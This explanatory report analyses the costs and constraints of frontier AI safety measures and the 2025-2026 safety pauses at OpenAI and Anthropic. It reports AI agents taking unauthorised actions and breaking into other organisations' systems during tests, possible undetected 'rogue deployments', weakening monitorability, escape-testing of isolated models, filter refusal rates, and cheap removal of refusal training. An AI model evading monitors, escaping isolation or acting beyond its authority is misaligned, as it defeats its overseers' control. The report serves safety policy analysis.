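One proposal for AI is a fund that would select and pay assessors on the developers' behalf. An independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society, which might reduce objections under competition law. The fund would set minimum qualifications for assessors and approve their methods. It would also rotate assessors so that none spent too long with one company, and give them a protected way to report interference. The Frontier Model Forum could provide the initial funding.

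Each company might pay 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When Koivula and Tlaie wrote in July 2025, top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. They compare this to what large American companies typically pay their auditors. Four companies would contribute $40 million to $200 million in total, and even the lower figure is about three times what METR received in 2024.

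Some frontier developers rent most of their compute, and the companies they rent from record the capital spending. Under this formula, such a developer could pay little while training very large models, so the levy would need to count rented compute as well. At the same rate, Anthropic's commitments of at least $417 billion would produce about $209 million, spread over the life of the contracts.

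A voluntary pool would also have the problem Mengesha describes, in which each developer would rather let another pay. Developers that contributed could threaten to leave if the fund chose assessors they disliked. A compulsory levy would solve both problems, but a legislature would have to approve it. Public funding would also need a legislature's approval, and it would offer less protection against a government that wants its country's companies to move fast.

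### Whether access is the real shortage

Many evaluators would object that money is no longer their main problem. METR's new funding commitments are several times its 2024 income, and Apollo had six people ready for OpenAI. They worry about the terms governing what they may see, whom they may question and what they may publish. Doubling Apollo's fee from OpenAI or its budget from donors would not change those terms.

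Small teams have also achieved a good deal when developers gave them access. The two researchers from METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring within about three weeks. For its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with confidential information about how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but it did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation. METR could hardly have reached either conclusion by testing released models from outside.

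Secrecy makes access harder to arrange because developers want to protect their models and methods, and evaluators want to protect their tests. A developer that saw the questions could train its model to pass. *Position* (2025), a paper on this "mutual privacy" problem, considers cryptographic methods and special hardware that might let an evaluator run a test without either side revealing its secrets. These methods could help with standard tests but would do less for an investigation like Apollo's, in which people need to read documents and follow up unexpected answers. For that, the summer trial used a simpler solution. OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers, who used company-issued devices that never left the building.

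More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as in-house safety employees, and to use evaluators who keep full editorial control. Developers could do both without waiting for the evaluation sector to grow. Restricted access explains the limits of OpenAI's programme better than a shortage of evaluators does, because the company had willing assessors and chose to let them see less than it had promised.

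However, if developers or legislators granted the requests everywhere at once, the shortage of people would soon become serious. Apollo's team of six covers one subject at one company. Teams of that size working continuously on four subjects at each of five developers would total 120 people, more than twice METR's staff.

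## What safety measures cost, for large and small developers

Developers could easily afford 120 outside evaluators. At $500,000 each, they would cost $60 million a year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, so paying for all 120 would add about 0.15 per cent to that one company's spending. Other safety measures cost much more. Some also lose the developer customers or time, and those losses don't appear in a budget.

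| Kind of cost | What the developer pays for | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | Building tests, training a filter, securing a data centre | The difficulty of the measure, however many customers the company has |
| Running costs | Filtering every request, monitoring every AI agent | The amount of use |
| Lost usefulness | Refusing harmless requests, slowing down staff | How often the measure gets in the way |
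| Delay | Releasing a model later | The length of the delay, and what rivals release in the meantime |

A fixed cost weighs more heavily on a small company, while a running cost takes a similar share of any budget.

### Tests and secure data centres

Testing an AI agent on existing benchmarks can be cheap. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine public benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each.

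Tests for dangerous behaviour can cost far more, because the tasks may be long and the behaviour rare. In an Anthropic safety experiment, nine agents worked on a research problem for 800 hours in total and used roughly $18,000 of compute, or about $22.50 per agent-hour, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At that rate, a 20-hour attempt costs $450. If a model misbehaves in one attempt in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen at least once, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Looking for one such behaviour in one model would therefore cost about $1.35 million.

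Comparing models with people makes evaluations more expensive. To establish how hard its tasks were, METR had skilled people spend more than 1,500 hours on 563 attempts (Rein et al., 2025, *HCAST*). The results can be used for many models, but once models master the tasks, someone has to build harder ones and pay people to attempt those too.

Secure data centres are by far the largest fixed cost. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, but that figure covers entire data centres, which would be very expensive even with ordinary security. The extra cost of the security must be smaller, but his estimate does not separate it. If security added $20 billion, that would be half of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year. A company of that size could raise the money over several years, but it could not yet buy a finished SL5 design.

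### Filters and monitoring

The best measurements of a running cost come from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, the filters it uses against biological and chemical misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Researchers wrote a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, had a model generate examples of both, and trained one classifier to check users' requests and another to check the answers. In a test with artificially generated attempts to get around the model's safeguards, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They increased the compute needed to answer requests by 23.7 per cent.

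A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced the overhead to about 1 per cent. Its system screens all traffic with a classifier that reads the model's internal signals and needs very little compute. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier that needs more compute.

If Anthropic spends 30 per cent of its $40 billion, or $12 billion, on serving customers and filters every request, the 2025 system would cost about $2.8 billion a year and the 2026 system about $120 million. Like the security example, this supports the view that methods matter, but here the method already existed in 2025 and further research made it more than 20 times cheaper to run.

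A rival without filters would have only a 1 per cent cost advantage on customer traffic. That is too little to explain why a developer would refuse to use filters unless its competitors used them too.

Developers also monitor the agents that work inside the company. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and a monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that another system reviewed the agents' records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week. Automated review reduced these to about 50 urgent cases for people to examine. If each case took an expert four hours, the work would occupy five people full-time. Human review on this scale is affordable, but its usefulness depends on whether the automated review selects the right 50 cases.

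### Lost usefulness and delay

The first constitutional classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 extra refusals per million requests, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The 2026 version refused 0.05 per cent of traffic, or about 500 requests per million. These averages don't show how refusals are distributed among users. A biologist who works with pathogens may run into the filter every week, while most customers never notice it.

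Much less is known about how far safety measures slow a developer's research. Anthropic's monitor blocked only about one agent decision in 47,000, but agents also have to wait while it checks the decisions it allows. The company counted more than a billion decisions in August. If each check took one second, the average agent would have waited about nine hours that month, or a little more than 1 per cent of its time.

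Isolating model weights would probably slow people down much more. RAND warned that SL4 would reduce productivity but did not say by how much. If the restrictions made a company's 2,000 researchers 10 per cent slower, it would lose the equivalent of 200 of them, and some of its expensive chips would stand idle while staff waited for approvals.

Delaying a model needs no new budget, but it can be the most expensive safety measure. If a model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month, releasing it six weeks late (about as long as the training delay Anthropic announced in November) would cost $1.5 billion in sales, more than 12 times the yearly cost of the 2026 classifiers in the example above. Some of those sales would only be postponed, and the rest would go to rivals.

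The view that no developer can act alone is most plausible for safety measures that delay releases or slow research. If every developer waits, customers have no better product to switch to, so the same six-week delay costs each company much less than it would if that company waited alone. Coordination would hardly change the price of a test or a filter.

### What the largest developers spend on safety

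Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Epoch AI, so a $20 million testing programme would have equalled 4.6 per cent of its compute spending. That spending has grown so quickly that the same programme would equal 0.05 per cent of it today. Epoch AI's analysis of who uses the world's AI chips notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

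Anthropic has also disclosed how much of its research compute goes to safety. It published the figures on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how much research its models perform and how closely it oversees them. News outlets reported the safety figures in three different ways:

- Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported that safety used about 6 per cent of all compute for AI research in a sample week in July, and 12 per cent of the compute for research that AI itself carried out. Mint and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* give the same account.
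- Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12 per cent of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.
- EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) took the 12 per cent to be the share of research compute that AI-driven research used for any purpose.

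Soni's account is the most credible. Three outlets agree on it, and Ghaffary's range looks like the same two numbers compressed, although "monitoring" is too narrow a word for safety research. No other outlet shares EconoTimes's reading, which was published five weeks after the announcement. If safety's share is 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent in AI-driven research, it must be below 6 per cent in the rest of Anthropic's research.

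The figure probably understates Anthropic's effort. According to Soni, when work advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work. Anthropic also said that some safety research depends more on people than on compute, Business Today reports. But the figure covers only one week, which may be unusual, and Anthropic did the classification itself.

If research took two thirds of a $40 billion compute budget, and safety took 6 per cent of that, safety research would use about $1.6 billion of compute a year. That is more than 20 times the commitments METR raised in 2026. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for a much larger share, at least a third of AI research budgets, to go to safety and ethical use.

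Regular, audited disclosure would make such figures more useful. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log and classify every job on their chips, publish the totals (perhaps every two weeks) and let an auditor check them. In their invented example, 64 per cent of compute goes to research on capabilities, 19 per cent to customers, 4 per cent to filters and 4 per cent to other research, including safety. They would count any project that improved capabilities at all as capability research, even if it also improved safety. This is stricter than Anthropic's rule, under which work that helped safety more than capability could presumably count as safety. Two companies doing the same work could therefore report different shares until they agreed on a definition.

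### Whether customers or researchers should give up the compute

Developers order most of their chips years ahead, so they cannot quickly buy more compute for safety. In the short run, they have to take it from serving customers or from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two options in a mathematical model.

The model has a single developer. At what Gan calls full speed, the developer uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent to serve customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. The model covers the period from when AI can do the work of a programmer to when it outperforms the best human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. A catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, can happen at any time in this period. A regulator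 wants to make this as unlikely as possible without reducing service to customers by more than a set amount or delaying any stage of progress by more than 12 months.

The danger has two parts. Some of it accumulates with every month spent at a given level of capability, and some comes with each increase in capability, however slowly the developer makes it. Safety research produces a stock of knowledge *S* that multiplies all later danger by *e*⁻ˢ, so knowledge gained early protects for longer. If *H* is the total danger added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is

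*P* = 1 − *e*⁻ᴴ.

If the compute for safety measures comes from serving customers, capabilities advance on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, progress slows. Safety researchers then have more time before each new level of capability, but the developer also spends longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for better models.

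Slowing research requires a large cut in its compute. Gan assumes that the pace of research depends on the square root of its compute, so halving the research share reduces the pace to 71 per cent. Because the total supply of chips keeps growing, this delays the final stage by only 4.1 months. More compute for safety also has diminishing returns. In the main comparison, customers can fund an increase in the safety share from 5 per cent to 14.8 per cent, but nearly tripling the share speeds up learning by only about 36 per cent under Gan's formula.

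Gan's main result is that whether to take compute from customers or from capability research depends on how many of the research chips customers can use once that research ends. If they can use all of them, delaying the end of research is a large loss to customers. Customers should then give up the compute, because this removes 0.084 units of danger per unit of lost service, compared with 0.062 if the compute comes from capability research. If customers can use none of the freed chips, delay matters little to them. Taking compute from capability research then removes 0.111 units of danger for the same loss, so research should give up compute too. The two sources are equally good when customers end up with 63.5 per cent of all compute.

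The answer also depends on capability research's initial share of compute. If that share is above about 64 per cent, capability research is the cheaper source of compute even if customers could use every freed chip. Gan calculates from one frontier developer's accounts that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that the compute should come from capability research. But some of that 73 per cent must have gone to safety research and internal use, so capability research's share was lower and may have been close to 64 per cent.

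With the best timing for safety work, customer-funded compute lowers the probability of catastrophe in the model from 75 to 51 per cent. These numbers are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk to 40 per cent, as in that example. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, the same policy lowers it to 14 per cent. The results therefore follow from assumptions about the danger and the value of safety research, and are not evidence for those assumptions. The choice between the two sources depends less on these assumptions, because the 63.5 per cent threshold is the same for both starting risks.

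The model mostly leaves out competition. The developer has no interests of its own, the regulator can enforce any division of compute, and the 12-month limit represents a rival that might catch up. Gan's results help identify a good allocation, but a real developer might reject it for the reasons in the second and third views.

Some people want to take compute from capability research in order to slow it down. In a blog post about their proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capability research to 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay the start of rapid AI self-improvement by a year. They do not expect a year to be enough to make AI safe, and would use the time to negotiate a more lasting policy.

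### The same programme at a small company

Two hypothetical developers spend $40 billion and $100 million a year on compute. Each uses 30 per cent of that budget to serve customers. The table shows the cost of four safety measures, based on invented prices, as a share of each developer's compute budget.

| Measure | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing programme, $20 million a year | 0.05% | 20% |
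| Six outside assessors, $3 million | 0.0075% | 3% |
| Five security staff, $1.5 million | 0.004% | 1.5% |
| Filters that add 1% to the compute for customers | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The five security staff are the minimum for the round-the-clock cover that SL2 requires. Four people on 40-hour weeks would cover only 160 of the 168 hours in a week, even without holidays or illness.

Price could plausibly explain why a small developer lacks the testing programme, since paying for it might mean giving up a fifth of its compute, but it can't plausibly explain why a large one does. The view that developers have the money but spend it elsewhere therefore fits large companies much better. A small company able to raise $100 million for chips might also be able to raise $120 million and pay for the tests, but that depends on whether investors will fund tests that don't improve the product. They are more likely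 to if customers or the law demand the tests.

A small developer can also avoid some of the fixed costs. It can use public tests, as Kapoor and colleagues did for $40,000, and run filters that others have trained. It also usually reaches a dangerous capability later than the leading developers. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best model with publicly available weights was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If the leaders publish their methods during those months, the followers don't have to pay to invent them. But leaders keep many dangerous-capability tests secret, and half a year is too short to plan and complete a large laboratory trial.

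AI may also make safety research cheaper for small developers. In the $18,000 experiment, Anthropic's agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week, according to The Next Web. A company with a $100 million budget could pay for many such projects. However, the result comes from a single task on which progress could be scored, and research without a clear score may benefit less.

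Lawmakers have tried to spare small companies the heaviest fixed costs, using criteria based on either the company or the model.

California's Senate Bill 53 bases a developer's duties on both training compute and revenue. A developer must publish and follow a safety framework only if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A developer that meets only the compute condition has lighter duties. It must publish a shorter report with each new frontier model and tell the authorities about serious incidents, within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has the same revenue threshold. It requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to Zhang and colleagues.

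Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can pay for safety staff out of its sales, but it is a poor measure of danger, and a company with little revenue can still be wealthy. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could train a frontier model and pay for extensive tests while its revenue stayed far below $500 million.

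In the European Union, a developer's main duties depend on its model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model can follow the Code of Practice to show that it complies with the Act. The Code accepts that small and medium-sized companies may need simpler ways to comply, in proportion to their size, and lets them ask the AI Office for support. Companies that follow the Code must still assess and reduce the risks and provide resources for that work, whatever their size.

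If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cost roughly $14 million. The Californian threshold is ten times higher and would cost about $140 million. The small developer in the example could therefore come under the European rules by spending a seventh of its yearly compute budget on one model, but could not reach the Californian threshold in one year even if it spent the entire budget that way.

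Lighter safety requirements for small companies leave a gap, because a dangerous model can do just as much harm when a small company trains it. Subsidising safety tests would do more to close this gap than exempting small companies does. A government institute could build a test once and run it for every small developer, so that each would pay only for testing its own models.

### Developers that publish their weights

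Money is often a secondary problem for developers of open-weight models, because anyone can download these models and run them without the developer's filters. Once the weights are public, the developer also can't monitor use, suspend accounts or withdraw the model after discovering a fault.

Training the model to refuse is also fragile. In *BadLlama*, Gade and colleagues (2023) removed the refusal training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while largely preserving its abilities. A developer might spend millions on refusal training that an attacker could undo for $200. This clearly supports the view that methods are missing.

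A safeguard for an open-weight model has to be part of the model and survive further training. The most promising evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the training compute. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material and performed as well as before on unrelated tasks. However, they were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it in the prompt. Filtering is also harder for cyberattacks, because much of the knowledge they require is ordinary programming.

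The developer can also test the model before publishing it, but a fair test must cover what attackers could turn it into. OpenAI did this before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it was still less capable than the company's closed model o3. OpenAI had the staff and training systems for this experiment, but a small laboratory would have to hire the staff and build the systems, or find an outside tester that has both.

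Many open-weight developers are Chinese, and they have much less income to spend on safety work than the leading American companies. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The average Chinese company of the six therefore earns about one thirtieth as much as the average of the two American ones, so the same testing programme would take about 30 times the share of its AI revenue. Those that belong to larger groups may be able to draw on other income.

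What these companies test depends on regulation as well as revenue. Zhang and colleagues describe a Chinese standard for generative AI services that covers 31 risks, including discrimination, unfair commercial practices and forbidden content. Developers must pass a security assessment before launching a service to the public, so they already need people who can test models, though mostly for risks other than catastrophes. DeepSeek reportedly also tested its models for cyberattack skills and the ability to copy themselves, but did not publish the results. If that report is correct, at least one open-weight developer could afford some of these tests, and publishing the results would have cost it little more.

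Tests only help if the developer is prepared to act on the results. When a closed model fails, its developer can add a filter and still release it. An open-weight developer whose model fails may have to retrain it on filtered data, offer it only through its own servers, or keep it private. Each option loses some of what the company hoped to gain by publishing the weights, such as wide adoption by programmers who would otherwise use a larger rival's model.

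## What developers did in 2025 and 2026 when they carried out costly measures

Anthropic and OpenAI have both slowed down or held back valuable models for safety reasons. These cases help identify binding constraints, because if a measure goes ahead soon after one condition changes, that condition was probably the missing one. Most of the cases date from the second half of 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed in that period that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

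| Measure | Trigger | Time taken | What the company moved or gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's stronger safeguards, May 2025 | It could not rule out that a new model would help make biological weapons | About 20 months from promise to launch | Work by many departments, compute for filters, some harmless requests refused |
| OpenAI's pause, August 2026 | The incidents | Two weeks for some training, until 28 August for the largest run | Training time and reportedly 5 to 10% of compute |
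| Anthropic's paused training environments and cyber tests, summer 2026 | The incidents | Several weeks | Some training, and about 150 product engineers |
| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | Further incidents | OpenAI's November statement gives no end date | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unauthorised behaviour | Still held back on 18 November | A public release planned for October |
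| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | A higher internal standard | At least six weeks | The start of its next model's training, and more than 100 technical staff |

### Safeguards that took 20 months

Anthropic introduced its stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4, more than a year before the incidents, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. The safeguards included filters on requests and answers, and more than 100 security controls, such as limits on how fast data could leave the servers that held the model weights. Anthropic later called the safeguards feasible at a reasonable cost.

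Anthropic had promised safeguards of this kind in September 2023. It went ahead without waiting for competitors, so they did not cause the delay. At first the company lacked a method, and it published its tests of the classifiers only in early 2025. It also needed departments to cooperate, and Karnofsky credits the old policy with that cooperation. The policy barred the company from releasing such a model without the safeguards, so departments that wanted the release had a reason to help.

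Anthropic also made the goal easier to reach. About a week before the launch, version 2.2 of its policy dropped the requirement that its security stop sophisticated insiders. Stopping insiders is hard without restricting what researchers can do, so the change avoided some of the productivity loss that RAND expects from stricter security.

### What the companies moved within weeks

OpenAI acted much faster in August 2026. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release while strengthening its research systems and extending its monitoring, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and restarted it on 28 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that the company shifted resources towards safety, reportedly between 5 and 10 per cent of its compute.

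If OpenAI spends the $50 billion on compute that Brockman expected for 2026, a shift of that size would be worth $2.5 billion to $5 billion over a full year. The Superalignment team reportedly could not get its promised share of a much smaller supply. No company can buy and install billions of dollars' worth of chips within weeks, so OpenAI must have taken the compute from other work. This is good evidence that priority had been the binding constraint.

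Anthropic temporarily stopped some of its training and the outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The paused training used the riskier of its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. But Anthropic mainly moved staff, reportedly transferring about 150 product engineers to safety and security work. Hiring that many would have taken many months, so part of what looks like a staff shortage in safety teams may be a decision to keep engineers on products.

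The transfers are weaker evidence about research that depends on rare skills. A product engineer can soon learn to repair a faulty training environment or secure a server, but may need years to become good at detecting deception in a model. The incidents may also have convinced managers that the danger was greater than they had thought. If so, they had given safety too low a priority because they lacked good information about the risk.

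OpenAI had another possible reason to train less. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that by 11 September heavy use of the Astra model had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A company that short of compute can use chips freed by a pause to serve customers, so the shortage may have made OpenAI's pause later that month less costly. The shortage cannot explain why OpenAI gave more compute to safety, which left even less for customers.

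### Safeguards that OpenAI first had to build

OpenAI used its pauses to build new safeguards. One is a monitoring tool that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they cannot resolve the alert in that time, the tool pauses the model automatically. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has built a similar tool.

OpenAI also rebuilt the systems in which it trains models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now restricts what each frontier model can do, runs it on a virtual machine that separates it from the underlying computer, and cuts off the whole cluster from the internet, so that models train without live access to it. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models then try to get out or to contact agents they should be isolated from. If they succeed, OpenAI learns that the barriers would not hold a model of similar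 ability.

OpenAI's new monitoring increases compute use by about 20 per cent, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI may be able to reduce this overhead, as Anthropic did with its classifiers, though monitoring an agent for hours is a different task from checking a single answer.

None of these safeguards required a scientific advance. Security engineers have used isolated networks and virtual machines for decades. OpenAI did lack finished systems suited to its models, which supports the view that methods were missing. But once it made these systems a priority, it was able to build the first of them within weeks, and it could presumably have done so a year earlier.

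Those first safeguards were not enough. Within a month of restarting its largest training run, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Either the company had decided too early that it was ready, or its engineers did not yet know what they needed to guard against. More staff would help with both problems, but OpenAI could discover some weaknesses only by running capable models.

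GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that developers lacked a method for making a model reliably stay within its instructions. OpenAI planned to release the model in October but stopped the release in late September because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour. More than seven weeks later, on 18 November, the company still cited it as an example of a model it was holding back. By then OpenAI had been moving compute to safety for three months, and it had a strong commercial reason to fix the model. It may have chosen to work on a successor instead, but otherwise the delay suggests that nobody knew how to fix Astra.

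Altman expects this kind of problem to continue. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that the immediate limits on progress "will be around monitorability and alignment". Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect a model's misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If that continues, a developer could spend much more on monitoring and still detect less misbehaviour.

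Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have similar doubts and no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. According to the report, some colleagues are debating whether to train new models at all. The anonymous sources may not be typical of the companies' staff, but a shortage of money or engineers alone would not easily explain these doubts.

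### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Anthropic announced its most expensive delay on 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading. It had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a very large dataset. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had not yet achieved the alignment and security it now required for its next generation of models. He denied that any incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

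Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the first group came mainly from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models. The second group includes some senior technical leaders. Anthropic therefore took people from work that makes its models more capable, which again suggests that it could have assigned more people to safety earlier.

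These employees have a lot of work to do. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. It is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number shows how much work was waiting, but not how serious the flaws were. Amodei says AI tools are finding flaws on this scale throughout the industry. Anthropic might have missed most of its own flaws without those tools, so low priority may not be the only reason it left them unfixed for so long.

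Anthropic has also delayed models it had already trained. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the company postponed the general release of some advanced models because they did not meet the standards it considered necessary, and limited internal use of one while tests continued. Amodei called such setbacks "costly delays", according to Scripps News.

Under the other new measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors. This gives researchers time to examine the model before it influences the next one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

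Such a rule has little effect when months pass between frontier models, as they do now, but it would have a large effect if AI systems could design and train their successors within days. With a 14-day wait, at most 26 generations of models could help build one another in a year, even if training took no time. Older models could still help with research during each wait, so progress would slow but not stop.

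### How far a developer can act alone

In September, both companies had treated slowing down as a joint effort. Siddiqui reports that Altman discussed a voluntary pause with his staff and wanted to coordinate it with rivals. Amodei (2026) also called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that his plan depended on others and on an exemption from American competition law. Eleven weeks later, he announced a delay that did not require an agreement or an exemption.

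OpenAI had acted alone even earlier, when it announced its August pause. Anthropic saw no need for one, according to Constantin, and PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI's caution with Meta's acceleration. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Altman and Brockman, says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that the company did not know whether other developers had comparable standards. A developer can therefore sometimes act alone.

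A weaker version of the claim is still plausible, because the delays lasted weeks and the companies' rivals were under similar pressure. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial, since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it. But OpenAI had also lost time to pauses that autumn, so Anthropic probably fell behind less than it would have against a rival working at full speed. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) estimates that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount.

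The waiting period is an example of what a developer will do alone and what it will do only with others. Amodei recommends that the whole industry initially wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* attributes the difference to investors' demand for new models. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, so the company may also want to see how a short one works first. If it keeps the wait at 14 days until a law or its rivals require more, the third view will be a better explanation.

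Anthropic gave up only part of the progress it could have made in those six weeks. In a footnote, Amodei acknowledges that smaller research projects continue and will make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company also announced two updated models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, which gave customers who wanted something new less reason to leave.

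METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a 12-week delay would have the year before. Even so, if Anthropic stopped for six weeks in a year and worked at the new speed for the other 46, it would make as much progress as it previously made in 92 weeks.

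Amodei believes that acting alone can also bring benefits. When a responsible practice leads recruits to choose Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works to some extent even for a company that is not in the lead.

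This anecdote comes from someone with an interest in the conclusion, but it suggests a benefit that the two-developer games don't include. In the first game, a developer whose rival skips the measure loses 1 by implementing it alone. If implementing it also attracted recruits worth more than 1, the developer would do better to implement it. Good recruits could plausibly make up for a six-week delay, but are less likely to make up for a pause of several years.

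Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but they had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to rely on voluntary action. Altman and Brockman call for shared standards so that more careful developers do not fall behind. They propose that developers prove they have adequate safeguards before training models beyond certain capability levels, but their statement announces no new delay at OpenAI. Amodei wants legislation because he sees no other way to ensure that everyone complies. He still considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that Amodei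 does not explain how he would find that out.

### What outsiders could not check

Nearly everything known about these measures comes from the companies that took them. Anthropic measures its delay against an internal schedule that outsiders have not seen. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Someone else replies that faking such a public claim would be risky because an employee would probably expose it. The transfer of more than 100 employees also suggests a real change, but only records of planned and completed training runs could show whether the delay was real. Embedded assessors with enough access could examine those records.

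Someone relying on public information in mid-August would not have known that Anthropic had paused some training and several kinds of tests. On 19 August, Constantin reported that the company saw no need to pause. Anthropic disclosed the pauses less than two weeks later. The two statements are compatible if the first referred only to the training of its largest models.

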